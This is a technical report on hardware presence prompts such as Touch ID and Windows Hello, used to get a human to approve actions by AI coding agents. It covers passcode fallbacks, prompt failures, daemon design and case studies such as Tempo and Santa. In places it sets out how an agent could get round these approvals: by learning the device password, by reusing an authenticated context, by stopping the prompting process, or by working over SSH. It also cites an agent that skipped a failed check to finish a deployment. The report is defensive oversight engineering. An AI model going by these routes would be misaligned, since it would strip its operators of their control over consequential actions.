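Microsoft defends the Windows Hello PIN by comparing it with a network password, which works from any computer. The PIN works on only one device, so a thief needs that device and must guess the PIN before the TPM blocks further attempts. An AI agent is already running on the device, so the need for physical access doesn't protect against it. The limit on guesses still helps, unless the agent has learned the PIN.

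Android lets each app choose whether to accept a biometric, the screen lock (the "device credential") or both. Developers make a similar choice when they create a key in Android's keystore. If an approval app accepts the device credential, anyone who has watched the owner enter that credential on the phone can approve actions.

### When one touch covers several requests

On Apple devices, an LAContext object stays authenticated after a successful prompt, so a program's second request through the same object can succeed without another touch. A comment in Apple's sample code warns that this is "usually not what you want". *LAContext and its usage in context of Local Authentication*, a developer's post on Apple's forum, quotes the comment and a 2022 Apple talk on signing keys. According to the talk, a program that attaches an authenticated LAContext to a private key can keep signing without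 further prompts until it invalidates the object. The developer found no documentation of how long the authenticated state lasts.

The shop's deployment tool could therefore get one touch for the tax fix, keep the LAContext object and use it to sign ten more deployments. The server would receive eleven valid signatures, with nothing to show that they came from one touch. Android's auth-per-use keys prevent this, but none of the flags in Apple's file limits an authentication to a single signature. The tool can prevent reuse by creating a new LAContext for each approval and invalidating it afterwards, but the company can't rely on that if an agent can modify the tool.

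Apple has a separate setting, touchIDAuthenticationAllowableReuseDuration, that lets a recent fingerprint unlock of the device replace a new touch. Its default is zero. *darwinTouchIDAuthenticationAllowableReuseDuration property*, a page in the documentation for the app-building toolkit Flutter, quotes Apple's explanation that authentication then succeeds "automatically, without prompting the user for Touch ID". If the deployment tool sets the period to five minutes and the developer unlocks the laptop with a fingerprint, an agent's request two minutes later succeeds without showing a dialog.

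The grace period doesn't apply to reading keychain items. That may explain why sschmitt sq, in *Does accessing multiple Keychain items with .userPresence force multiple biometric prompts*, reported a new prompt for every item despite setting the longest period allowed. The LAContext post describes trying the setting on iPhones and Macs and never getting it to work. Because the behavior is hard to predict, a tool for consequential actions should leave the period at zero.

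### Why fallback matters more with agents

A person who picks up someone else's device has to guess the passcode or have seen the owner type it, but software has more ways to obtain it. A developer might paste a Mac's account password into a chat so that an agent can install a package, or save it in a setup script that the agent later reads. The sudo command normally prompts for the same password, so the password also passes through the terminal, where many coding agents run.

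Fingerprints and typed passwords also reach the system by different routes. On Apple devices the fingerprint sensor sends its data to the Secure Enclave, so an ordinary program cannot insert a fingerprint. Typed characters pass through the operating system's general input system, and programs can generate them as well. An operating system may block simulated typing in a particular dialog, but if the agent has the password, only that block stops it from approving its own request.

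Sensor protection also varies on Windows. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* describes an optional feature that isolates the biometric check from the rest of the system. Administrators can see in the event log whether a sensor runs in a "Virtual Secure Mode" process, which is isolated, or a "System" process, which isn't. A company that relies on fingerprints because software can't imitate them should check this on its PCs.

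### A passcode can add a new fingerprint

Apple's *About Touch ID advanced security technology* states that a user must enter the passcode or password to add a fingerprint. Anyone who has the device and knows the passcode can therefore enroll their own finger, which OWASP's *MASTG-TEST-0270* describes as an attack on apps that accept any enrolled biometric. The biometryAny flag keeps the passcode out of the approval dialog, but it doesn't stop someone from adding a finger this way and then approving deployments as the developer.

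An agent can't enroll a new fingerprint alone, because enrollment needs a real finger, but a colleague or partner could. If the key is protected with the biometryCurrentSet flag, enrolling a new fingerprint invalidates it, and the next approval fails. An app fails OWASP's test if it protects sensitive data with any other flag.

A program that uses the yes-or-no interface can check for new fingers another way, by comparing Apple's hash of the enrolled biometrics with the value it saved earlier. The hash doesn't reveal what changed, and a major system update can also alter it. The program makes the comparison itself, so this check has the same weakness as the yes-or-no result.

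biometryCurrentSet also creates work for honest users. A developer who enrolls a second finger of their own loses the approval key and has to register a new one with the server. If the server accepts an account password for this registration, then anyone with the password can set up a new approval key, and the flag has achieved little. The server should require a colleague's approval or a device that the developer registered earlier. On managed Macs, administrators can avoid some of the trouble by blocking changes to fingerprints, one of the settings in Swif's *Apple Security Access Control Policy*.

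The code of tsafe, a command-line tool that stores passwords and keys, shows how a fallback can return after a developer removes it. In May 2026 the tool switched from userPresence to biometryCurrentSet because, according to comments in the code, the old flag accepted the device password and kept working after someone enrolled a new finger. But Apple allows this kind of protection only in properly signed programs. When macOS refuses the request, tsafe stores the password in the ordinary login keychain, prints a note, and reports success. Reading the password then doesn't require a fingerprint each time.

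That may be a reasonable convenience for a password manager on a developer's own machine, but a tool that guards deployments should fail closed, refusing the action when it can't show or complete the prompt.

### False matches and lucky guesses

Apple puts the chance that a random person's finger matches one enrolled finger at less than 1 in 50,000. If that figure applies to each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false match in the five attempts allowed is

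1 − (1 − 1/50,000)⁵ ≈ 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000.

Enrolling more fingers raises the risk of an accidental match. With five fingers, Apple puts it at 1 in 10,000 per attempt, or about 1 in 2,000 over five attempts. A Mac allows only three fingers per user. Apple gives a risk below 1 in 1 million for Face ID, but warns that it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. These are Apple's own figures for accidental matches, and they don't cover a copied fingerprint or a finger pressed to the sensor while its owner sleeps.

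An iPhone allows ten wrong passcodes before it locks. Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* lists delays that grow from one minute after the fourth wrong attempt to eight hours after the ninth, so using all ten guesses takes more than twelve hours. Ten guesses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a random four-digit code and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a random six-digit code. The six-digit code gives better protection than the fingerprint.

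Apple doesn't enforce the ten-guess limit on a Mac after the user has logged in, because malware could otherwise deliberately use up the attempts and destroy the user's data. An agent runs after login, so the limit doesn't restrain it. Apple says one passcode attempt takes about 80 milliseconds on its hardware. If guesses on a logged-in Mac took that long, a program could try every six-digit code in about 22 hours, but trying every six-character password of lowercase letters and digits would take more than five and a half years. A Mac used for approvals therefore needs a strong password, even if its owner rarely types it.

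### Did Touch ID lead people to choose stronger passcodes?

Apple argues that a fingerprint reader makes a long passcode practical because the user types it less often. *On the Impact of Touch ID on iPhone Passcodes* (Cherapau, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people with Touch ID used longer passcodes.

They began with 90 iPhone owners in public places in Vancouver, 41 of whom used Touch ID. The researchers did not ask for anyone's passcode. Participants gave its structure instead, replacing each character with a letter for its type, such as D for a digit. From this the researchers calculated entropy, a measure of how many passcodes of that form exist:

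entropy in bits = length × log₂(number of possible characters)

Passcodes averaged 15.88 bits of entropy for Touch ID users and 15.61 bits for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. A four-digit PIN has about 13.3 bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities. Of the 41 Touch ID users, 29 had a four-digit PIN.

An online survey gave a similar result. The researchers recruited 1,219 people but kept 374, mainly because many failed to send photographs confirming their phone and locking method. Touch ID users averaged 14.61 bits and the others 14.13. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.95 bits lower for Touch ID users to 1.91 bits higher, so a large effect is unlikely.

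Cherapau and colleagues also interviewed 21 Touch ID users to find out why they kept short passcodes. Nine misunderstood how Touch ID and the passcode work together, and some of these believed a thief couldn't unlock the phone without their finger. Six didn't know that an iPhone accepts a password with letters. In the online survey, more than 30% of participants didn't know this, and more than a quarter of the Touch ID group thought fingerprint protection was enough.

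In the Vancouver survey, 52 of the 90 participants had also told somebody else their passcode. In the online survey, 61% knew the code to another person's phone. For the shop, sharing matters as much as the length of the code, because the developer's partner could easily be the one who approves an action by passcode.

The study's participants chose whether to use Touch ID, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The entropy formula gives "1234" the same score as a random PIN, so the study could not detect whether Touch ID users chose more or less predictable digits. The study also predates Apple's change to six-digit passcodes as the default later in 2015.

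In *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed*, Markert, Bailey and colleagues (2020) asked 1,220 people in the United States to choose a PIN on their own phones, imagining that it would unlock the device. The researchers then simulated an attacker who tries the most common PINs first, using lists from earlier leaks. Ten guesses found 4.6% of the four-digit PINs and 6.5% of the six-digit ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that the longer PINs were safer. With 100 guesses, the attacker found 16.2% of the four-digit PINs and 13.3% of the six-digit ones.

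| Attack | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Five false-match attempts, one enrolled finger | 0.01% |
| Ten guesses at a random four-digit code | 0.1% |
| Ten guesses at a random six-digit code | 0.001% |
| Ten guesses at a four-digit code chosen by a person | 4.6% |
| Ten guesses at a six-digit code chosen by a person | 6.5% |

By these figures, a stranger is several hundred times more likely to get past a fingerprint prompt by guessing a typical passcode than by touching the sensor. Of the 573 participants who unlocked their phones with a fingerprint, half had a four-digit PIN as their backup and about a quarter had a six-digit one.

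The simulated attacker knew nothing about the phone's owner. Many participants based their PINs on birthdays and anniversaries, which an agent with access to the owner's email and calendar could look up. People guessing without a prepared list, however, may do worse against longer codes. In a study by Bailey and colleagues (2023), novices correctly guessed fewer six-digit PINs than four-digit ones.

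Blocking common codes helps if the blocklist is long enough. Apple's warning list of 274 four-digit PINs made little difference in Markert's experiment, and about two thirds of the people who saw the warning ignored it. When the researchers banned 2,740 PINs, 100 guesses found only 1% of the codes. Assigning random codes would remove the problem, but people have to remember them. *Learning Assigned Secrets for Unlocking Mobile Devices* (Schechter and Bonneau, 2016) compared two ways to teach such codes. One added an assigned PIN after the user's own, and the other rearranged the keypad so that typing the familiar PIN traced a random sequence of positions.

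### Whether approvals should be biometric-only

A user on 1Password's forum wants the fingerprint to be mandatory, objecting that Windows Hello lets people skip it and type the PIN. The draft of OWASP's *MASTG-TEST-0268* similarly treats falling back from a biometric to the device passcode as a weakness for sensitive transactions.

A passcode fallback is useful when a developer has a bandaged finger or a broken sensor, or is working with the laptop's lid closed over the fingerprint reader. When Apple introduced Touch ID, it acknowledged that sweat and hand lotion could interfere with it, according to 9to5Mac. A biometric-only rule would also keep some people from approving anything, because sensors can't read their fingerprints reliably or a disability makes the sensor hard to reach. A passcode also has one security advantage, since nobody can enter it using a sleeping person's hand. Cherapau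 and colleagues mention a boy who unlocked his sleeping father's iPhone with his father's hand in 2014.

Most of these problems concern access to the device, and its owner needs some way to get back in. A single deployment doesn't need the same guarantee. The server can refuse the tax fix and let the developer try again with a dry finger or an open laptop, which delays the fix by a few minutes. Refusal does more harm if the shop is offline at night and the only developer on duty has a broken sensor, so the company should set up an alternative in advance.

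A second device is usually the best alternative. The developer could register a phone or a security key in advance and use it when the laptop's sensor fails. A PIN typed on the phone doesn't pass through the laptop, so an agent on the laptop can't enter it unless it can also control the phone. This also works for people who can't use a fingerprint reader, without accepting the laptop's password. Someone who takes both devices and knows the PIN can still approve a deployment.

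If a company accepts the laptop's passcode, its server should at least be able to detect when somebody used it. Android can report to the app whether the user authenticated with a biometric or the screen lock, but the company has to trust the app to pass this on correctly. Apple's "true" result and the verification bit in WebAuthn don't distinguish the two. On a Mac, the company could register two Secure Enclave keys for each developer, one with biometryCurrentSet and one with devicePasscode. The server could then identify the method from the key that produced the signature, and hold any production deployment signed with the passcode key until a colleague approves it too.

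## Developer reports: prompts that fail when a background process asks

A fingerprint or passcode can only approve the tax fix if the developer sees the dialog. That's rarely a problem when someone clicks a button in an app and the prompt opens on top of it. An AI agent usually triggers the prompt less directly. It runs a command that calls a background process, which then requests a fingerprint while the developer is typing in another window or away from the computer.

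Most of the evidence about these failures comes from support forums and bug trackers. A report there can show that a prompt fails on some combination of hardware and software, but not how often, because people whose prompts work have no reason to post and nobody counts the prompts that succeed. In many reports, the only explanation of the cause is one user's guess.

### Sessions, windows and keyboard focus

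A dialog can appear only in a graphical session. On Windows, each session has its own window station, an object that contains the desktops where windows open. Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Sessions* lists three desktops: one for signing in, one for the screen saver, and an interactive one for the user's programs. A window that opens in one session doesn't appear in another.

Windows services, the equivalent of system daemons, once shared a session with the first user who signed in at the machine. Marcho (2007), in *Application Compatibility*, explains that this made them a target, because they ran with high privileges alongside ordinary programs. Since Windows Vista, services have run in Session 0, apart from users. If the shop's deployment service opened a dialog there, nobody would see it, and the service would seem to have stopped working while it waited for an answer. 2BrightSparks' *Understanding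 Sessions in Windows* describes this problem. A service can call WTSSendMessage to show a simple message box on the user's desktop, but the user can only click a button in it, not provide a fingerprint.

On a Mac, a process called the window server draws everything on the screen. According to an Apple technical note quoted in a mailing-list message by davez (2006), agents (LaunchAgents, Apple's per-user background processes) can "connect to the window server" and daemons can't. The distinction still holds. Microsoft's *macOS Platform APIs*, a guide for developers of AI agent software, lists dialogs among the things that a LaunchAgent can show and a LaunchDaemon (a system daemon) can't.

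Remote shells have the same limitation. A developer who connects to another machine over SSH gets a command line but no desktop. In *Unable to launch my application before user login*, someone restarted a Mac, connected over SSH and could not start an app because no one had signed in at the machine yet. A headless machine (one without a display) may never have a graphical session. Many cloud servers that run coding agents are headless and also have no fingerprint reader.

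Inside a session, the dialog also has to come to the front and receive keyboard focus, so that the user's typing goes to it. Operating systems limit how a background program can take focus, because it could otherwise interrupt the user or capture a password meant for another window. On Windows, a program that isn't allowed to come forward typically gets a flashing taskbar button. These limits protect the developer from malware, but they also apply to genuine approval prompts from background processes.

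Android is stricter about requiring the app to be in the foreground. According to its documentation, an app opens a BiometricPrompt from its own screen, and Android dismisses the prompt when the app leaves the foreground. Since Android 10, background apps generally can't open a new screen. If the shop sends approval requests to the developer's phone, the approval app has to post a notification and wait for a tap before it can request a fingerprint.

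On Linux, polkit can only show a dialog if an authentication agent is running in the user's session. Full desktops such as GNOME start one automatically, but minimal window managers often leave that to the user. *Authorization prompt dismissed error [Linux]* describes this problem with 1Password's command-line tool under two such window managers, i3 and Sway. The tool reported "authorization prompt dismissed" although no prompt had appeared, and starting an authentication agent fixed it. Polkit can distinguish the two cases, since its command for checking permissions, pkcheck, returns one exit code when no authentication agent is available and another when the user dismissed the dialog.

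### Where Apple supports Touch ID

In *Touch ID doesn't work on the lock screen from a launch agent*, a developer wanted a LaunchAgent, a type of background process, to request a fingerprint at the lock screen. This had worked in macOS Catalina, although without the usual dialog. In Big Sur, released in November 2020, evaluatePolicy failed with error -1004 and the message "Can't show UI while not in a console session", where the console is the machine's own screen and keyboard. Quinn, an Apple support engineer, replied that there was no workaround: "We only support Touch ID from a standard app context." Quinn added that Touch ID had stopped working for a network extension, a background component that handles network traffic, in about macOS 10.15, and that it wasn't expected to work in plug-ins that run before login.

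Quinn had earlier investigated why many programs get a dialog that accepts only a password. Quinn wrote a test app that requested administrator rights, then requested the same rights through AppleScript, Apple's scripting language. The AppleScript dialog offered Touch ID with a password button, while the test app's dialog offered only the password. The system component behind both dialogs has a hard-coded check that skips Touch ID for programs not signed by Apple. Quinn had published this by February 2021, when Voisin (2021), in *[tlu] test request* expressed surprise that an Apple employee had to build a test app to learn how Apple's dialog worked.

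*Integrating TouchID with Authorization Services* describes a similar, earlier test on macOS 10.13.4. Apple's authopen tool lets the user choose between Touch ID and a password, but when a developer replaced Apple's signature on the tool with another one, only the password option remained.

The shop would run into this limitation if its deployment daemon asked macOS for administrator approval. The developer would have to type the account password, which an agent might know. An ordinary app can avoid the problem. MattN reported in *Implement ReauthenticateUser method for TouchID-enabled MacOS devices* that Firefox's dialog for confirming the user's identity accepted only a password, and Mozilla's staff fixed this in Firefox 65.

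Several products show Touch ID prompts from a LaunchAgent, including Tempo's approval client and an SSH tool called sod, which Botanica (2026) sells as a minimal way to log in to servers with a fingerprint. They run after the user has logged in, so they don't contradict the failure at the lock screen. But given Apple's answer, a company has little reason to expect that such a setup will keep working in the next release of macOS, or that Apple will treat its failure as a bug.

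Authentication prompts from several iPhone extensions, small components that run inside other apps or system features, have failed with the same error, -1004. Apple's *LAError* lists it as notInteractive, meaning that displaying the authentication dialog "is forbidden".

- *iOS 12* (2018), a bug report, describes a Siri extension that could request a fingerprint on iOS 11 but not on the iOS 12 beta. The report is still listed as open.
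- In *Failed with the error*, a Safari extension stopped working on the iOS 13.3 beta. It failed when it opened a prompt and also when it tried to sign with a key, so the key-based interface doesn't remove the need for a foreground app.
- *Reply to Biometrics error LAErrorNotInteractive in network extension* (2022) concerns a password manager's extension for filling in passwords. It worked in Safari. It failed when the user opened a protected PDF in the Files app or used the phone as a keyboard for an Apple TV, with the message "Caller is not running in foreground".

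None of these reports records a fix. The third macOS 27 beta, in July 2026, did fix a regression that affected an ordinary app. *macOS 27 beta* reports that Touch ID failed with the message "Caller is not Apple signed" when the app used a particular Apple interface component.

### Five ways a prompt goes wrong

Sometimes no dialog appears because the program that should show it isn't running. Bitwarden, another password manager, has a browser extension that depends on the Bitwarden desktop app for fingerprint prompts. *Biometric unlock is currently unavailable* traces one such failure to users who hadn't started the desktop app, though a later user had the same error and nobody had yet established why. In *macOS Network Extension deactivation fails with authorizationRequired*, an app running as a LaunchDaemon got an authorization error when it tried to turn off a network extension. macOS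 never notified the app that it needed the user's approval. The developer's test build worked, so running as a daemon may not have been the only cause.

Other prompts open behind the windows the user is looking at. In *Re: Windows Hello opens in background and doesn't function correctly*, VaderIsLukesDad had to switch to the Windows Hello dialog manually before scanning a finger for 1Password. Several users reported the same thing in early 2026. 1Password's staff called it a known issue and suggested unlocking the desktop app first or clicking the flashing taskbar icon. One user replied that they always opened the desktop app first and still had the problem, and no fix appears in the thread.

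An earlier 1Password complaint, *SSH approval prompt opening behind all windows on desktop* (2023), is closer to the way agents work. The user was approving SSH connections and signatures on commits (saved sets of code changes). On Windows 11, the approval dialog opened behind all other windows "nearly 100% of the time". This happened much less often with other kinds of request, and the user had also seen it on Linux. The percentage is one person's impression of one computer, but the pattern makes sense because an SSH request comes from another program, not from a click in 1Password.

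Bitwarden had a similar problem in 2025. *Windows Hello prompt not focused when unlocking chrome browser extension* describes users having to click a minimized Windows Hello dialog in the taskbar, in one case after upgrading to version 2025.5.0. Suggested workarounds included a script that brings the dialog forward, staying on an older version, and unlocking with a PIN. An approval system loses most of its value if users turn off fingerprints to avoid a hidden dialog.

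A dialog can also be visible but not respond. In *Touch ID does not focus when locked 1Password is opened*, a user running 1Password in full screen on macOS 12.2 had to click on the Touch ID prompt before it would respond to a finger. *TouchID need to be relaunched multiple times* (2024) describes a user who had to open the prompt two or three times before it worked, which broke scripts that needed SSH keys or stored secrets. 1Password's staff couldn't reproduce the failure. Six months after the first post, the user found that it stopped when they turned off a rule in yabai, a program that arranges windows automatically. During the failures, the SSH command had reported only that signing and communication with the key-holding program had failed. A coding agent couldn't tell from that message that a dialog was waiting for a finger.

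1Password's command-line tool has a history of prompts that close at once. In *BUG: cli auth prompt immediately dismissed with Apple Watch* (2022), the first user saw the dialog flicker and then an error inviting them to try again. Over the following year, other users connected it with three conditions:

- a paired Apple Watch that could unlock the Mac;
- a closed lid, with the laptop connected to an external screen;
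- a Mac that required the password because its biometric unlock had expired after 172,800 seconds, which is Apple's 48-hour limit.

Locking and unlocking the Mac helped in the third case, and one user's SSH keys worked again after they turned off the watch. 1Password's staff collected diagnostic files, but the thread ends without a fix. Apple's system may also cancel authentication if another app comes to the foreground, according to *LAError.Code.systemCancel*. An agent that opens a browser window to test the online shop could therefore accidentally close the prompt for its own deployment.

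Closing a MacBook's lid can also make Touch ID unavailable on an external keyboard. In August 2022, a developer on Apple's forum found that canEvaluatePolicy reported no usable sensor with the lid closed, even though a Magic Keyboard with Touch ID was connected. 1Password users saw a message that Touch ID was unavailable because the lid was closed. In *Touch ID is unavailable when your macbook lid is closed*, user_forum_1pwd fixed this with a 1Password update and a restart. Another user still had the problem with that update installed, and found that it affected other Apple dialogs too. A year later, terjesb (2023) described a missing sensor again in *Touch ID not available on MacBook w lid closed w Magic Keyboard*. Connecting the keyboard by cable for ten minutes and restarting the Mac seems to have fixed it.

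Docking stations may also cause trouble. JonasKrausch (2025) reports in *macOS Tahoe* that Touch ID didn't work in 1Password at the office, where the laptop was docked. It worked again at home without the dock, and later at the office too, so the dock can't be the whole explanation.

Calling canEvaluatePolicy first doesn't reliably predict these failures. In February 2022, a developer on Apple's forum reported that the function returned true while the user's Apple Watch was asleep, and that the request then failed immediately. The opposite happened in 2026, according to another post on the forum. An app's logs showed seven checks that found no biometrics available on an iPhone with Face ID set up, and the problem later went away. The shop's tool can use the check to choose a helpful message, but it should rely only on the result of the prompt itself for confirmation.

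### A daemon that holds the action and a process that asks

The reports suggest dividing the work between two programs. A system daemon holds the deployment credentials, where the agent can't reach them, and keeps the deployment waiting. A per-user background process in the developer's session shows the prompt. On a Mac, the tax fix would go through these steps:

1. The agent asks the daemon to deploy a specific version of the code to the production servers.
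2. The daemon stores the request together with a new random number and an expiry time. It checks that somebody is logged in and that the screen is unlocked.
3. The daemon sends the details to the per-user process in that person's session.
4. The per-user process writes the text of the dialog from those details. It asks the Secure Enclave to sign a hash of the details and the random number.
5. macOS shows the prompt, the developer touches the sensor, and the Enclave signs.
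6. The daemon computes the hash again from its own copy of the request, and checks the signature against the public key that the developer registered.
7. If the request is still pending, the daemon marks it as used and starts the deployment. It includes the signature so that the server can check it too.

yasyf, in *cc-sudo*, has built something close to this for agents that need to run a command with administrator rights on a Mac. A verifier that belongs to the administrator account creates the random number, checks the signature, and then runs exactly the command that it hashed. An agent can't get approval for one command and substitute another, or use a captured approval twice.

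The prompt comes from a companion program, which yasyf describes in *authkit*. authkit displays the command about to be signed, marks any part it had to leave out, and adds the full hash. It doesn't accept an explanation from the program that calls it, so a dishonest caller can't display a harmless command while the developer's touch signs a destructive one. authkit is also a complete signed app, so it is closer to the context that Apple supports than a bare background program would be.

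The per-user process is the weaker half, because the agent might stop it or send it misleading requests. macOS restricts the approval key to apps with the right signature, so the agent can't simply replace the process with a program that shows false text. yasyf describes authkit as "defense-in-depth, not the boundary" and relies on the administrator-side verifier, the touch and the random number to stop an agent from gaining administrator rights.

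Windows supports the same division. According to Microsoft, a service that receives a request from a user's program can get that user's access token and pass it to the CreateProcessAsUser function. The new process starts in the user's session, where it can open a dialog.

On a headless machine, the prompt has to appear somewhere else. When a Mac is locked or the command arrives over SSH, cc-sudo can send the request to another Mac that the user has registered. The developer touches the sensor there, and the verifier on the first Mac checks the signature against the second Mac's key. Haacked's *Remote commit signing* (2026) applies the same idea to code changes made on remote machines. The signing key is in a Mac's Secure Enclave, and an app called Secretive asks for Touch ID or an Apple Watch before each signature. The remote machine, where an agent might be running, never has the key.

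### Timeouts, duplicate requests and crashes

The daemon needs a rule for every way in which the answer can fail to arrive.

| What happens | What the daemon does |
|---|---|
| The developer doesn't answer before the timeout | Refuses the deployment and rejects any signature that arrives later |
| The developer presses cancel | Refuses, and doesn't show the same request again for a while |
| The agent sends the same request twice | Connects both to one pending request and one prompt |
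| A different request arrives while a prompt is open | Puts it in a queue |
| The screen is locked or nobody is logged in | Tries a registered second device, or waits until the timeout and refuses |
| The per-user process crashes | Refuses the request and waits for a new one |
| The daemon crashes | Discards all pending requests when it restarts |

The daemon must enforce the timeout itself, because the dialog may stay open. Apple's *LAError.Code.appCancel* explains that a program can cancel an authentication in progress by calling `invalidate`. But in October 2023 a developer on Apple's forum reported that this didn't close a Touch ID prompt triggered by signing with a key. The developer of the tax fix might return from lunch, find an old dialog and touch the sensor. The resulting signature would be genuine, and only the expiry time in the daemon's records would stop the deployment. The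 tool could make the prompt cancellable by opening it with `evaluatePolicy` and signing afterwards, but the authenticated `LAContext` could then approve further deployments.

Duplic

ates are common because agents and servers retry requests that seem to have failed. According to da Silva, Tempo's system gives each request an identifier derived from the event that triggered it, so repeated notices of the same event produce only one prompt. It also allows each user only one open approval at a time, to avoid confusion about what they are approving. This limit may also help avoid a technical problem. According to a 2026 post on Apple's forum, some iPhones running iOS 26.1 or later have hung on the biometric screen when an app used a protected key twice within a few seconds. Waiting ten seconds between the two uses prevented the hang.

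If requests are queued, the timeout for each one should begin when the daemon passes it to the per-user process. Otherwise a request could expire before anybody sees it. Without the pause after a cancellation, an agent that keeps retrying could show the dialog repeatedly until the developer gives in.

If the developer is away, the daemon might wait for the screen to unlock and then open the prompt immediately. This is risky because a developer who has just unlocked the laptop with a fingerprint may still have a finger on the sensor, and could approve the request before reading it. It would be safer to show an ordinary notification and open the prompt only after the developer clicks on it.

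The daemon should record the approval as used before it starts the deployment. If it did so afterwards, a crash between the two steps could leave the approval valid, and the same touch could deploy the code twice. With the approval recorded first, a crash may still prevent an approved deployment, so after a crash the daemon should check with the server whether the deployment went through and request a new approval if it didn't.

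### Failing closed or letting the action through

All the rules in the table fail closed, but some programs let the action through instead. In *bwx/touchid/mod.rs*, part of a command-line tool that handles passwords and SSH keys, the function require_presence asks for Touch ID on a Mac. On every other system it returns true, so that the rest of the program doesn't need to check which system it is running on. This may do little harm in bwx, because the tool's settings also treat the biometric check as off on those systems. But if the shop copied the function into its deployment tool and ran the tool on a Linux server, the tool would treat every deployment as approved.

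Letting the action through when the prompt fails is especially risky with an AI agent, because the agent can often cause the failure. It can stop the per-user process, or connect over SSH to the laptop it runs on and run the deployment tool where no dialog can appear. An agent could do this without being hostile; the one in Anthropic's account that skipped a failed check was only trying to finish a deployment.

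yasyf allows one exception. authkit returns different exit codes for a refusal, a locked screen, an untrusted caller and a device with no way to check a biometric or passcode. A calling program may fall back to a weaker check only in the last case. That is reasonable for clearing a laptop's network cache, which is the example in cc-sudo's instructions. For a production deployment the daemon should refuse there too, since a missing sensor is no evidence that the developer wants the code to go live.

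Failing closed can block or delay legitimate actions. Malware that can't approve a deployment can still block one by repeatedly stopping the per-user process. If the shop is overcharging customers, a dialog hidden behind a browser window could delay the correction until someone notices the dialog. A registered phone or security key limits the delay, and a test prompt at the start of each working day would reveal a missing sensor before an emergency. cc-sudo includes a diagnostic command that opens a real prompt for this purpose.

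The daemon should also report why it refused. *WebAuthn API error messages too vague when Touch ID is unavailable* (Miller, 2021) describes an attempt to create a passkey in Safari with the laptop's lid closed. Safari showed no dialog and reported that the user had cancelled the request. The bug's status is still "new". If the shop's daemon made the same mistake, its log would record that the developer refused a request they never saw, and the agent might abandon a tax fix that the developer wanted. cc-sudo avoids this by returning 103 when the user denies a command and 104 when the prompt is unavailable.

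## Case reports: approval systems built on these prompts

Companies already use presence prompts to approve code changes, program launches and access to secrets. How much one touch approves varies widely. At Tempo, it approves a single code review, while in 1Password's command-line tool it can give an agent access to a whole account for up to twelve hours.

The available accounts come from companies explaining the designs of their systems and from users, who mostly describe what bothers them. Neither group reports how often people approve the wrong request, how many requests they refuse, or how much harm the prompts have prevented.

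### Tempo: a fingerprint for each code review

Tempo named its system Voight-Kampff, after the device used to tell humans from artificial replicants in the film *Blade Runner*. The company first used the system for pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague reviews before they are added to the main code. The system has a server and a client program on each employee's Mac.

When an employee enrolls, the client creates a Secure Enclave key with the biometryCurrentSet flag, and the server links the public key to the employee's identity.

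If the online shop used Voight-Kampff, the tax fix would go through these steps, which follow da Silva's description:

1. The coding agent opens a pull request on GitHub, the service that hosts the code. GitHub refuses to merge it until Voight-Kampff reports that the review is complete.
2. A reviewer reads the change and approves it on GitHub's website.
3. GitHub notifies the Voight-Kampff server.
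4. The server checks that the notice really came from GitHub and that the review applies to the latest commit. It then creates an approval request.
5. The server sends the request to the reviewer's Mac over a connection that the client keeps open.
6. The client shows a Touch ID prompt with the repository (the code project), the pull request and the commit.
7. The reviewer checks that these match the review they just left, and touches the sensor.
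8. The Secure Enclave signs the approval, and the client sends it to the server.
9. The server verifies the signature, records the result and tells GitHub that the check has passed.

The reviewer normally sees the prompt just after clicking "approve", so an unexpected prompt is easier to notice. If an agent used the reviewer's GitHub token to approve the tax fix, the reviewer would get a prompt about a review they hadn't written. They would have a clear reason to refuse, though they could still touch the sensor out of habit.

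The signed data contain four fields:

- `approval_id` identifies the request.
- `decision` records the answer, such as "approved".
- `se_fp` identifies the Secure Enclave key. Da Silva calls it a fingerprint, but it has nothing to do with the reviewer's finger.
- `ts` gives the time.

The server accepts the approval only if it passes all of these checks:

- The request exists, belongs to the logged-in user, is still pending and hasn't expired.
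- The signed identifier and decision match the request that the client is answering.
- The signed time is recent.
- The key belongs to a device that the user has registered and that is still active.
- The signature is valid for that device's public key.

These checks stop anyone from reusing an old approval. Each request expires after a short time, though da Silva doesn't say how long. A `dedupe_key` field and a limit of one live request per user prevent duplicate and overlapping prompts.

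None of the four signed fields identifies the code. The server's records link the approval identifier to a commit. An auditor could later use the signature to confirm that the reviewer's key had approved a certain request, but would have to trust Tempo's records about which commit the request was for. The signature would remain valid even if a bug linked the request to the wrong commit. Tempo could fix this by adding the commit's hash to the signed data, much as cc-sudo signs a hash of the command.

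The signature doesn't cover the text in the prompt either. The reviewer might see one commit while the server's records contain another, and the signature wouldn't reveal the difference. This matters most if malware controls the laptop, a case the formal analyses examine.

Tempo writes each result to a table that nobody can alter afterwards, so it could probably count how often reviewers refuse. Da Silva doesn't give such figures and says only that the system's simplicity and security have served the company well. The post also doesn't describe a fallback, so a reviewer with a broken sensor would presumably have to ask a colleague to review the change.

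### Santa: a fingerprint before a program starts

Santa is a Mac tool that companies typically use to allow or block programs outright. In February 2026, its developer, North Pole Security, added a way to hold a program until someone at the Mac confirms with Touch ID or an Apple Watch. The feature requires a subscription to Workshop, North Pole Security's management service.

The security team writes a rule for a program, and Santa evaluates it when the program is about to start. The rule can depend on the command's arguments, the folder it runs in, or the programs that launched it. North Pole Security's example rule requires a fingerprint when Chrome is started with the `--remote-debugging-port` option and otherwise lets Chrome start normally. Many coding agents control the browser through tools such as Playwright, which starts Chrome with this option. Malware has used the same kind of connection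 to inject scripts into websites where the user is logged in.

North Pole Security's *The Complete Guide to CEL in Santa Rules* describes two forms of the Touch ID prompt. With `REQUIRE_TOUCHID`, Santa first shows its own dialog, and the user presses "Approve" to open the prompt. With `REQUIRE_TOUCHID_ONLY`, the prompt appears immediately. The version with the dialog seems better for consequential actions, because a developer who is resting a finger on the sensor can't approve the request by accident.

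The security team can also write a message explaining why Santa requires verification. This message is harder for an agent to falsify than one from the program awaiting approval. Because the team writes it in advance, though, it can explain the rule but not what a particular command will do.

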